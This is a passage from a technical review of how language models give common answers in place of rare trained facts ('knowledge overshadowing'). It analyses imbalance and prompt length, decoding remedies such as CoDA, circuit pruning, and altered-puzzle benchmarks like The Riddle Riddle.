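Newer research also tends to study frequency and length separately. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examines how well models can name who wrote academic papers. Models made fewer errors on highly cited papers, and the correlation was similar for three wordings of the prompt. This tests whether wording changes the effect of frequency, but not whether context length does. The paper also uses a rank correlation, which would stay the same even if the error rate fell twice as steeply under one wording, as long as the order of the papers did not change.

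*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on documents of 32,000 tokens or more. Most models fabricated more answers as the documents got longer, though a few fabricated fewer. Length in this paper means the amount of text given to the model, and a longer document does not necessarily have a higher L.

### Indirect signs of an interaction

The 2024 natural-language tasks offer a rough comparison, because L is about 1.7 in the published time example and 8 in the negation example. The last column of this table treats R as an ordinary percentage:

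| Model | Task | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Time | 45.7% | 70.5% | 24.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Negation | 72.7% | 83.0% | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Time | 36.6% | 59.4% | 22.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Negation | 73.6% | 88.3% | 14.7 | 2.7 |

Measured in percentage points, imbalance has less effect on negation for both models. Measured in odds, its effect is still smaller on negation for Llama-2 but nearly equal on the two tasks for Mistral. Most of Mistral's apparent interaction comes from the higher starting rate on negation. Llama-2's interaction could come from length or from any other difference between the tasks, such as how models handle "not".

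The flatter length curves that Zhang and colleagues found for larger models could be a ceiling effect. A rise from 90% to 95% multiplies the odds by about 2.1, as does a rise from 50% to 68%. In any case, the curves compare the effect of length across model sizes, so they do not show whether length changes the effect of P.

Corrective decoding reduces the influence of the shared context while the model is choosing its answer, and its benefit changes with both P and L. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study, the rare answer became harder to recover as overshadowing got stronger. Their 2024 figures for Llama-2-7B on random tokens show that this pattern depends on how the benefit is measured. The method reduced the error rate from 56.3% to 38.5% at 10:1 and from 96.1% to 82.6% at 100:1. The relative reduction in the error rate was smaller at 100:1 (14%, compared with 32% at 10:1), but the odds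 of an error fell by a larger factor (5.2, compared with 2.1).

For Phi-2, the benefit was smaller at 100:1 on both scales. Measured in odds, the benefit changed with imbalance in opposite directions for the two models. Even if imbalance and length each change how well a remedy works, they may do so independently of each other.

Imbalance and length may interact in the generalization bound, because it multiplies the length factor μ by the complexity C. Zhang and colleagues treat C as constant, so P and L appear in separate terms that add. For many kinds of model, however, C is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Four times as many dominant examples would then halve both C and the effect of any change in μ. Length would matter less at high ratios, whereas in the dilution example above it can matter more. But the bound only limits the loss on dominant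 facts, so we can't use it to determine how often rare prompts get the wrong answer.

### The ceiling and extreme ratios

The straight line in log P must flatten near the ceiling, because once every rare prompt gets the dominant answer, adding dominant examples cannot cause more errors on those prompts.

Because HR cannot exceed 100%, two large effects must also interact to some degree when measured in percentages. Suppose HR is 60% when P and L are both 5, and raising either one to 50 brings it to 90%. Raising both cannot bring it to 120%, so the second increase must add less than the first. A study that tested only high values of P and L would find this smaller second increase even if the causes were independent in log-odds.

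A sigmoid avoids impossible rates and gives different forecasts at extreme ratios. If we draw both curves through Llama-2-7B's rates on the time task at 10:1 and 100:1, they continue as follows:

| Ratio | Straight line in log P | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000:1 | 95% | 87% |
| 10,000:1 | 120% | 95% |
| 1,000,000:1 | 170% | 99.4% |

If the model recalls the dominant facts perfectly, the line predicts that it would avoid giving the dominant answer to about 5 in 100 rare prompts at a ratio of 1,000:1, while the sigmoid predicts about 13. That difference would be large for anyone deciding whether to add training examples.

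Neither forecast is reliable so far beyond the data. The sigmoid fits the middle of this task's data poorly, and the real curve might level off well below 100%. Some rare facts may also contain clues that the model can use at any ratio, such as the building project near the Pyramids, for which the answer is "Cairo".

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers would need to train a separate model for each combination of P and L. They could set the imbalance ratio P to 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. The models trained at a ratio of 1 would show how often the error occurs without imbalance. To vary L without changing the total length, they could give every prompt 100 random tokens and make 50, 20, 10, 4, 2 or 1 of them distinguishing, so that L is 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100.

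Each ratio should also be tested with several absolute counts, such as 1, 3 and 10 examples of the rare fact, to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the counts. Any interaction between P and L might also change with the number of examples. The full design has 126 combinations, or 630 training runs with five repetitions of each. Using small models would reduce the computing needed.

Equal training is harder to arrange because the effect of P depends on when we measure it. In many of Huang and colleagues' runs, R climbed to nearly 100% and later fell to 0%. Higher ratios made the errors appear earlier and disappear sooner, so at a late epoch a model trained at 100:1 could make fewer errors than one trained at 5:1.

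Huang and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to their fixed dataset size. They built the data from groups, each with one rare example and P dominant ones. At six tokens per example, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 groups at 5:1 but only 4,300 at 100:1. The models therefore had about 17 times fewer rare examples to learn at 100:1.

To avoid this, every run could contain the same number of groups, with unrelated strings added to bring the smaller datasets to a common size. All models would then get the same number of updates and train on each rare example equally often. Researchers should measure HR and recall after every epoch until the models have learned the rare examples, since any single epoch could fall before the peak for some models and after it for others.

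They could then fit this equation to the results at each stage of training:

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{HR}}{1-\mathrm{HR}} = a + b\ln P + c\ln L + d\,\ln P\,\ln L$$

The parameter d measures the interaction between imbalance and length. If d is zero, a tenfold increase in P multiplies the odds of the dominant answer by the same factor at every value of L. If d is positive, imbalance has a stronger effect when L is high, and extra examples of rare facts would help most where their wording is close to that of a competing fact.

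The test needs many prompts, especially when R is near 100%. Phi-2's R on random tokens rose from 72.5% at 10:1 to 99.0% at 100:1, which multiplies the odds by 38. If the second figure were 98.5%, the factor would be only 25. With the rates in the invented table and 500 independent prompts per cell, chance could make the effect of P on the odds look up to 1.7 times as strong at one length as at the other. With 5,000 prompts per cell, this factor falls to about 1.2. Prompts given to the same trained model are not fully independent, so the test also needs the repeated runs.

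A first answer might not require new experiments. Zhang and colleagues' appendix suggests that they built 100 sets for every pairing of ratio and length. If they did, and trained separate models on them, they could publish the error rate for each pairing.

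## Evidence from attention heads, altered decoding and pruned circuits

Changing how a trained model processes a prompt can sometimes show whether it never stored a rare fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it. Suppose a model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". If giving "Groundhog" more influence, without further training, changes the output to "Day", the model must already have stored some link between "Groundhog" and "Day", which the dominant association with "Year" overrode.

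A failed intervention proves much less than a successful one, since the model may lack the fact or the intervention may be too weak. Success can also mislead, because a method that only suppresses "Year" might produce "Day" as the model's second choice after "Happy", regardless of the distinguishing token. A useful control would be to test the method on a word from outside the training data, as in "Happy Walrus". If it also produces "Day" there, it has not recovered anything specific to "Groundhog".

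### How the errors rise and fall during training

Huang and colleagues tracked R during training as part of PhantomCircuit, a set of methods they presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, from scratch on 0.26, 2.6 or 26 million random tokens, with L fixed at 5.

Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and later fall of R in many of these runs to changes in the rare prompts' share of the total loss. Suppose that P is 100 and all examples start with the same loss. The rare example then contributes 1/101 of the total, or about 1%, so the updates mostly improve the dominant answers. Later, the loss might be 0.01 on each dominant example, or 1 in total, but still 5 on the rare one. The rare example now contributes 5/6 of the total, or about 83%, so the updates mostly correct the rare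 answer. In the experiments, R began to fall as this share approached its peak.

The share rises automatically in any model that learns the dominant facts first, so it is not really a separate cause. A better test would multiply the loss on rare examples from the start of training and check whether R still rises as high.

Larger models reached a high R sooner and also recovered sooner. If, for example, a large model peaked at epoch 5 and recovered by epoch 15, while a small one peaked at epoch 10 and recovered by epoch 30, the large model would make more errors at epoch 5 but fewer at epoch 20. So the claim that larger models overshadow more could depend on when the researchers measured R.

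Epoch counts are also hard to compare between studies. Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models for about 40,000 updates over 40 epochs. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size, but a single pass through their 2.6 million tokens takes about 27,000 updates. However, each rare example appears only once in a single pass, compared with 40 times in 40 epochs.

Huang and colleagues saw slower recovery on natural language than on the same number of random tokens, which they attribute to the more complex relationships between words. The test used invented facts, such as the energy source of a "Starfire Crystal Engine", which is "Pure Nova" under five conditions and "Quantum Flux" under a sixth. The initial rise in R was small or absent, probably because these models had already been trained on ordinary text and could learn the dominant pattern almost immediately.

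Models can go through a similar phase even when no fact is more common than another. In *How do language models learn facts?*, researchers trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, all equally common. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall, and predicted them at those frequencies regardless of the person. Its performance then plateaued for a time almost proportional to the number of people, and it learned facts about individuals only after that.

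The plateau lasted longer with more people, which resembles how Huang and colleagues also found that models recovered more slowly on larger datasets. It also means that giving some answers based on shared wording is a normal stage of learning.

### Attention to the distinguishing token

Huang and colleagues looked for circuits to see what changes inside a model as it recovers. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers (small networks that process each position separately) and whose edges carry information between nodes. A circuit is a subset of edges that accounts for most of a particular behavior.

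To find the circuit for a pair of prompts, they run the model on both and record how each node's output differs. They then use gradients to estimate how much the difference along each edge affects a score, the rare answer's logit minus the dominant answer's. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, so this score equals the log-odds of the rare answer against the dominant one. Finally, they remove the edges whose estimated effects are close to zero.

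In the random-token prompts, the distinguishing token is one of five, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give it 20%. Huang and colleagues define high-attention heads as those that give it more than 20%. When R fell, high-attention heads appeared in the circuit, and the circuit's average attention to the token increased. When R rose, some of these heads disappeared, and the average decreased.

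They traced one example through a circuit of 400 edges. A head in layer 5 attends strongly to the distinguishing token and passes its output to the next feed-forward layer. When they converted the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction, the rare answer overtook the dominant one at layer 5.

This fits the idea that models make the error when they neglect the token. But the method searches for the parts of a model that respond to the difference between two prompts, so we should expect some of them to attend to that difference. A stronger test would force the layer-5 head to spread its attention evenly in a model that answers correctly, and check whether the dominant answer returns. Doing the same to other heads would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

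The biography study, *How do language models learn facts?*, includes an intervention of this type, although it concerns learning instead of recall. The researchers saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training, then trained new models that used these patterns in place of their own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned facts about individuals without any plateau. So attention to the right words speeds up this learning.

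Attention patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the original model gave little attention to people's names when it predicted an attribute, and more to surrounding words such as "works for". Those words indicate the type of answer, but the specific answer depends on the name. In terms of overshadowing, the model first learned to rely on the shared context, which delayed its use of the distinguishing tokens. Each person appeared equally often, so imbalance did not cause this.

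### What pruning recovers

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct errors by running only the circuit. They fine-tuned the Pythia model with 410 million parameters on invented facts at 5:1 and picked rare prompts at random during the recovery phase, when the model still gave dominant answers to them. For each prompt, they searched for the number of edges that most favored the rare answer over the dominant one, and pruned the rest. These are the probabilities, in percent, for their four published examples:

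| Subject of the prompt | Dominant answer, full model | Dominant answer, pruned | Rare answer, full model | Rare answer, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrono-Filter | 73.7 | 15.0 | 20.4 | 32.2 |
| Psionic wave emitters | 37.2 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 46.3 |
| Ectoplasmic Conduit | 49.3 | 28.0 | 2.4 | 47.2 |
| Shard Relic | 91.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 51.0 |

(In the preprint, the full and pruned results for the Chrono-Filter appear to be in each other's columns. The log-odds printed beside them match only if we swap them back, as in this table.)

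After pruning, the rare answer ranked first in all four examples. The full model had already ranked it second in three of them, so those predictions were not far from correct.

The search makes this weaker evidence that the model had stored the facts. It selects edges because they favor the rare answer, and Huang and colleagues found that the score had several peaks as they added edges. With so many versions of the model, one of them might favor almost any plausible answer. For the Ectoplasmic Conduit, the full model gave 33.1% to a token that belonged to neither answer. If the same search could make that token the most likely output just as easily, the success with the rare answer would be little evidence that the model had stored it.

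We also can't tell from four examples how many errors pruning corrects. Huang and colleagues describe the method as specific to individual prompts and leave a full evaluation to future work.

### Contrastive decoding, step by step

Contrastive decoding keeps the whole model and changes only how it picks the next token. Zhang and colleagues published two versions, self-contrastive decoding (SCD) in 2024 and CoDA in 2025. Both compare the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions when one token is missing.

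Here is how CoDA would handle "Happy Groundhog" with some invented probabilities, treating each word as one token:

| Next word | Full prompt | "Groundhog" masked | Log of the ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 60% | 80% | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Day | 30% | 5% | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Birthday | 9% | 14.9% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Hour | 1% | 0.1% | 2.30 | −2.70 |

1. Mask "Groundhog" and compute the probabilities for both prompts.
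2. Discard any word with less than 1% of the top word's probability in the full prompt. The limit here is 0.6%, so all four words stay.
3. Divide each word's probability in the full prompt by its probability in the masked one, and take the logarithm.
4. Use these values to decide whether the model is neglecting "Groundhog". If it isn't, mask a different token and start again.
5. If it is, use the log ratios as scores, with a correction for words like "Hour", and output the word with the highest score.

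The model originally gave "Year" the highest probability, but "Year" is even more likely without "Groundhog", so its score is negative. "Day" is six times as likely with "Groundhog" as without it, so it gets the highest score.

The correction in the last step prevents absurd answers such as "Hour", which is improbable in both prompts but has the highest ratio. Zhang and colleagues also apply the 1% rule to the masked prompt, where the limit is 0.8%, and "Hour" falls below it. They call such words escaping tokens. For these, CoDA subtracts the lowest masked log-probability among the words that "Groundhog" made less likely, here that of "Birthday", instead of the word's own. The score for "Hour" is then ln 0.01 − ln 0.149, or −2.70.

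SCD works much the same way, but it deletes the token instead of masking it and uses a different formula to decide whether the model is neglecting it. It also needs a detection threshold for each model family.

### Deciding which token the model neglects

The fourth step is the least clear. CoDA adds up the negative log ratios and a term meant to reward escaping tokens. In the example, the total is (−0.29 − 0.50) − 2.70, or about −3.5. Zhang and colleagues state that a negative total means no overshadowing and a positive one means the model is neglecting the token. By that rule, CoDA would make no correction for "Groundhog", even though the model gives "Year" a higher probability.

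The stated rule also conflicts with their description of the two terms. They say the sum of negative ratios measures the extent of overshadowing and the reward term measures how far some words escape it, which would make a negative total the warning sign. Huang and colleagues do look for the most negative sum when they use a simplified version, without the reward term, to find the distinguishing token.

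Even with the sign reversed, the sum helps to locate the distinguishing token but doesn't show whether the answer is wrong. If a model ignored "Groundhog" completely, the two sets of probabilities would be identical, so every log ratio would be 0. If it used the word correctly and gave "Year" only 5%, the ratio for "Year" would be −2.77. A very negative sum can therefore mean that a token has a large effect on the answer.

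The formula for SCD has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues say that words that become more likely when the token is present should add nothing to the warning score, but their formula gives one such word, "Day", a score of 0.54. The code may use the intended signs in both cases, but anyone working from the papers alone has to guess them.

Published detection scores are mixed. SCD's F1 score ranges from about 42% to 84% across models and tasks. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors the method catches. For CoDA with Llama-2-7B-chat, Zhang and colleagues report prediction accuracy of 40.4% on the time task and 53.3% on random tokens.

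### How many errors the two methods correct

CoDA nevertheless produced more correct answers than ordinary decoding on every overshadowing test. These are the percentages of answers from Llama-2-7B-chat that exactly matched the expected one:

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time task | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 |
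| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 |

Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with an increase from 39.5% to 61.2% on the time task.

Only the time task and the random tokens test whether a model can recall a rare fact from training. The MemoTrap prompts include the unusual ending in the instruction. NQ-Swap, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the answer in a passage with another name, then gives the model the passage and the question. If a passage about France called its capital Oslo, the expected answer would be "Oslo", and a model that answered "Paris" from memory would be wrong. The improvement on NQ-Swap therefore shows that CoDA makes a model follow its prompt more closely, but not that it helps the model recall rare facts.

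DoLa, an existing method, compares predictions from different layers of the same model without masking anything. It produced about half of CoDA's improvement on the time task (12.2 points versus 23.6) and somewhat less than half on random tokens. So some of these errors can be corrected without singling out the distinguishing token. CoDA's extra improvement is better evidence that the token still carries useful information.

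Even that evidence would be stronger with the "Happy Walrus" control, which tests an unfamiliar token. In the random-token data, each shared context leads to only two answers, so a method that makes the dominant answer less likely has a good chance of producing the other one. If CoDA gave the rare answer just as often after an unfamiliar token, its success would not show that the model had linked that answer to the right token.

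With CoDA, Llama-2-7B-chat still failed on 35% of the time questions, 53% of the random-token prompts and 73% of NQ-Swap. Masking the wrong words doesn't seem to be the main reason, because accuracy on the time task stayed between 63.7% and 67.4% when Zhang and colleagues used four different language-processing tools to select them. The model may not have stored the facts it still got wrong, or their influence may be too weak for CoDA to recover.

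The side effects on ordinary tests were small. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. It rose by 0.3 to 2.2 points on three other tests. The table labels the method SCD, so these figures may describe the older version.

In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues report that SCD cut error rates by 11.2% to 39.4% in relative terms. The largest reduction was for Phi-2 on the time task at 10:1, where the rate fell from 23.1% to 14.0%. The smallest was for Llama-2-13B on questions about celebrities, where it fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. For Llama-2-7B on the time task at 100:1, the rate fell from 70.5% to 52.4%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong.

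One of the alternatives in that study is a rough test of length. The researchers repeated the less common condition in the prompt, which makes the distinguishing part longer and so lowers L. With four shared tokens and one distinguishing token, L would fall from 5 to 3. The error rate fell in 9 of the 19 comparisons and rose in the other 10. This suggests that lowering L when asking the question does not reliably reduce errors. It doesn't rule out an effect of L during training, and the repetition also made the prompts unlike those the models had trained on.

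### Giving rare facts more weight in training

The most direct test of the imbalance explanation would be to change the balance during training. Researchers could keep a 100:1 dataset but multiply the loss on the rare example by 100, so that both facts have the same total weight. If R then fell to about the level of a 1:1 dataset, the unequal weights would be the likely cause. Showing the rare example 100 times per epoch would have a similar effect but also add updates.

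Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods, which are common for classifiers, don't suit text generation. Someone would have to list every condition in the training text that might overshadow another, which is impossible for a large corpus. This is a good reason to look for other remedies in practice, but the experiment is still possible with their random-token data, because the researchers already know every dominant and rare example in it.

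*How do language models learn facts?* varied how unevenly people appeared in its biographies by making the frequency of the person at rank i proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 0, everyone is equally common. When α is 0.7, the most common person in a population of 10,000 appears about 630 times as often as the rarest.

Uneven data shortened the plateau, most of all with α between 0.6 and 0.8, because the model could learn to attend to names from the people who appeared often. But it slowed the later stage, in which the model learns about each individual, because some people appeared so rarely. With a limited number of training steps, some imbalance could therefore increase the total number of facts learned.

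The best results came from training the model first on a subset of the people, then on everyone equally. This model gained more knowledge than models trained on even data throughout or on a fixed uneven mix. Early imbalance is therefore not necessarily harmful, provided that the rare facts get enough weight later.

These experiments measured knowledge of the whole population, not how often a common person's employer or birthplace replaced a rare person's. They also kept the number of training steps fixed, so making some people more common made others rarer, unlike in the overshadowing datasets.

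Rebalancing after the main training may also be possible. When the researchers fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of its earlier knowledge within a few hundred steps, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause the same damage. Someone could therefore train a model on overshadowing data until R is high, continue training on equal numbers of dominant and rare examples from the same dataset, and count the dominant answers to rare prompts after every epoch. Comparing this model with one given the same number of extra updates on the original mix would separate the effect of the new balance on any improvement from that of longer training.

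## Observations of pretrained and deployed models

If common facts displace rare ones outside constructed datasets, models trained on ordinary text should make the same error, and make it more often when the competing fact is more common. To check this, researchers need to count facts in the training text, which most companies keep private. But the training corpus of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is public. The corpus, called Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens.

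Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo-7B five prompts that each combine a category with a less common condition, such as "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists". They then counted how often Dolma mentions that combination and its more common counterpart. In this table, P is the ratio of the two counts. L is simply the number of words in the prompt, since one word distinguishes each prompt from its counterpart:

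| The prompt asks for | Wrong names in the answer | Mentions in Dolma | P | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female AI scientists | Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio (men), Emine Saner (journalist) | 431:0 | undefined | 7 |
| Male nurses | Danielle Haddad (woman), Stephen Reisinger (soccer) | 112,177:5,124 | 21.9 | 6 |
| Black scientists | George Smith and Linton Wells II (white), Daniel Chee Tsui (Asian), Dorothy J. Hart (actress) | 120,650:15,204 | 7.9 | 6 |
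| Homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446:4,045 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Someone who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365:7,265 | 1.6 | 12 |

(The 2024 paper labels the larger nursing count as male, which the 2025 paper corrects.)

The first row shows how rough the counts are. It reports no mentions of female AI scientists in Dolma, which would mean that any error was due to missing information. But OLMo's answer begins with Fei-Fei Li, a female AI scientist, so the corpus must contain text about her that the count missed. A search for both conditions together would overlook a biography of Li that never uses the word "female".

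Counts can also be too high. Dolma mentions male nurses 5,124 times, but a mention doesn't have to name anyone. An article about the shortage of male nurses, for example, might not. OLMo needs facts about particular people to answer the prompt, and these could be very rare. So this row doesn't show that a model can get a fact wrong after seeing it thousands of times.

In the last row, the common version is only about 1.6 times as frequent as the rare one, so imbalance alone is unlikely to explain the error. This prompt also has the highest L, which is consistent with shared wording contributing to the error. But models often overlook "not" anyway, and the question is odd because almost everyone who ever lived is a correct answer. OLMo's reply begins "You are referring to", as if the question were about Einstein.

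Zhang and colleagues conclude that OLMo consistently satisfies the category and ignores the added condition, but their own examples are less consistent. Emine Saner is a woman but not an AI scientist, so she meets the condition but not the category. The answer about marriages includes a correct example, Ellen DeGeneres and Portia de Rossi. It also misnames David Burtka's husband, the actor Neil Patrick Harris, as Neil Patrick Gaskarth, and the counts do not explain that mistake.

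For three prompts, the researchers also list a competing category: journalists for the AI scientist prompt, soccer for the nurse prompt, and actresses for the scientist prompt. Each category matches a wrong name in the answer. If the researchers picked these categories after reading the answers, the matches are weak evidence, because almost any wrong name belongs to some category that is common in a large corpus.

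Five hand-picked prompts also can't give an error rate. A better test would draw hundreds of pairs from Dolma, including some with equal counts, and prompt OLMo with both versions of each. Researchers could then compare how often it names men when asked for women with how often it names women when asked for men.

### A dead cat and two researchers

Zhang and colleagues also report errors by three newer models in 2025. They could not measure P for these models because they did not know how often the relevant facts appeared in the training data. For one of them, GPT-4o, they changed the prompt length instead.

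Zhang and colleagues base their example on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom. The atom has a 50% chance of decaying, which would release a poison and kill the cat. In their version, the cat is dead from the start. GPT-4o answered 0% when they asked in one sentence how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, but 50% when they listed the contents of the box, including the dead cat and the radioactive material.

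They attribute the change to L, because the surrounding text grew while "dead" remained a single word. However, the new text also describes the apparatus that makes 50% the usual answer in the original thought experiment, so the longer prompt gives the model more cues for that answer as well as more words.

Two other prompts could help distinguish between these explanations. One would add the same number of words about something irrelevant, such as the color of the box and the weather outside. The other would keep the apparatus but lengthen the distinguishing part, for example by adding that the cat died last week and a vet confirmed it. If GPT-4o still answered 0% to the first, length alone would not be enough to cause the error. Each prompt would have to be run many times, since a single answer could be due to random sampling.

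In the second example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling* and answered "Kaplan, Yi Tay". The answer is partly right, because Yi Tay is the paper's first author, but Jared Kaplan is the first author of a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. Both titles start with "scaling laws", but nine distinguishing words follow in the title DeepSeek-V3 was given. Even if the whole question counts as shared context, L is only about 2. A long shared context is therefore an unlikely cause of the error, although Kaplan's fame could be one.

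The third example fits both causes better. Asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. "African" is the only distinguishing word among the prompt's eleven. Text about machine learning probably mentions Bengio far more often than any African researcher, but this is a guess without access to the training data.

### Famous puzzles with small changes

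The dead cat is one of a larger set of tests that change a well-known puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) collects slight variations on familiar riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. The GitHub user cpldcpu started the collection in May 2024 and published version 0.3 in January 2025. Because such collections are public, later models may have trained on the altered puzzles, which could make them look better at noticing changes than they are.

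These tests differ from overshadowing because the altered puzzle may never have appeared in the training data, so the model has to work out the answer instead of remembering it. The common puzzle can still interfere, but a wrong answer does not show that the model failed to retrieve a rare fact.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) edits 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. One puzzle begins with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. The question is whether they can all become the same color, and with these numbers they can't. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all become maroon.

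All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals but only 19.6% of the easy versions. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the easy versions.

To find out whether familiar wording was responsible, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a different setting but the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became fans of three soccer teams. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the nine models in this comparison:

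| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models improved with the new wording, by an average of about 11 points. This is better evidence of interference than the gap between the original and easy versions, because both easy versions require the same reasoning. Some of the rewording may also have made the puzzles clearer. For o3, the improvement was only about three puzzles out of 64, so it could easily be due to chance.

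Four annotators also checked how much of the original solution each model had carried over. GPT-4o got 78 of the 97 easy puzzles wrong. In 31 of these cases it gave a near-copy of the original solution, and in another 32 it used parts of it. The o1 model got 39 puzzles wrong, giving a near-copy in 22 cases and using parts of the original in another 10. It made half as many errors as GPT-4o, but the number of near-copies fell by less than a third.

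The first of these counts is the closest equivalent to HR, the rate at which the dominant answer appears on rare prompts. It was 32% for GPT-4o and 23% for o1. The true rates may be higher, because a model can give the old answer with a different argument.

### Newer models and better-remembered riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays for one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which fits a one-night stay, so there is no puzzle. Nine models answered each version of every riddle ten times.

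On average, the models were right about 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them word for word. The last column shows how many it completed almost exactly, again for six of the nine models:

| Model | Original riddles correct (%) | Altered riddles correct (%) | Original riddles recited (%) |
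|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in how closely it reproduced the text lowered its odds of answering the altered version correctly by 24%, which would reduce an accuracy of 50% to 43%. The same increase raised its odds of solving the original riddle by 43%.

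When a model's training data is private, its ability to recite a riddle is useful evidence about imbalance, because a model probably recites a riddle better if it has seen it more often. Recitation is an imperfect substitute for a count of how often each riddle appears in the training data, since some riddles may be easier to memorize than others after the same number of repetitions. Memory also can't fully explain performance on altered riddles, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited equally many riddles but scored 51 points apart on the altered versions.

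The study did not test length, but researchers could use its riddles to do so. The altered cowboy riddle differs from the original in only one word in twenty, so its L is 20. Another riddle describes an echo as something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. Its altered version changes 6 of the 21 words, so its L is 3.5. With 30 pairs and nine models, researchers could test whether a high L predicts more errors among riddles that a model recites equally well. The published riddles and answers might be enough for this, though 30 pairs is a small sample and the changes also differ in content.

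The scoring would also need more detail. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there was none. It may have repeated the original answer or made up a new trick, and only repeating the original answer would count towards HR.

Human participants showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the original riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which participants already knew the riddle. People who know a riddle might also give its usual answer without noticing a changed word.

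### What extended reasoning changes

Reasoning at length before answering could help with altered puzzles by giving the model another chance to detect the change. In Malek and colleagues' test, the four reasoning models solved 64% of the easy puzzles on average, and the other six solved 31%. The reasoning models were also newer or stronger in other ways, and they did better on the original puzzles too, averaging 89% against 74%.

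A comparison within one model family gives the opposite result. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the reasoning variant of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 36% of the easy puzzles in the smaller set, while the standard model solved 53%. It also did 22 points worse on the reworded versions, so the familiar wording was not its only problem.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variations of 25 puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Of the variations that only one of these two models solved, o3 solved 48 and GPT-4o solved 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%. Each pair consists of two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, although the paper describes these as comparisons of thinking and non-thinking.

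Some of the variations are themselves tricky. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting any fur wet. The river can't be frozen in hot weather, so the intended answer is presumably that the dog is bald. A model could miss this answer even if it had never seen the original puzzle.

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their nine models used extended reasoning. This may not be true of the Gemini models, which they ran with default settings. Malek and colleagues classify Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, and it may have reasoned without being told to. If so, reasoning was not enough to prevent the errors, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 47.0% of the altered riddles. The clearest test would be to run the same 2026 model with reasoning switched on and off, using original, altered and reworded versions of each puzzle.

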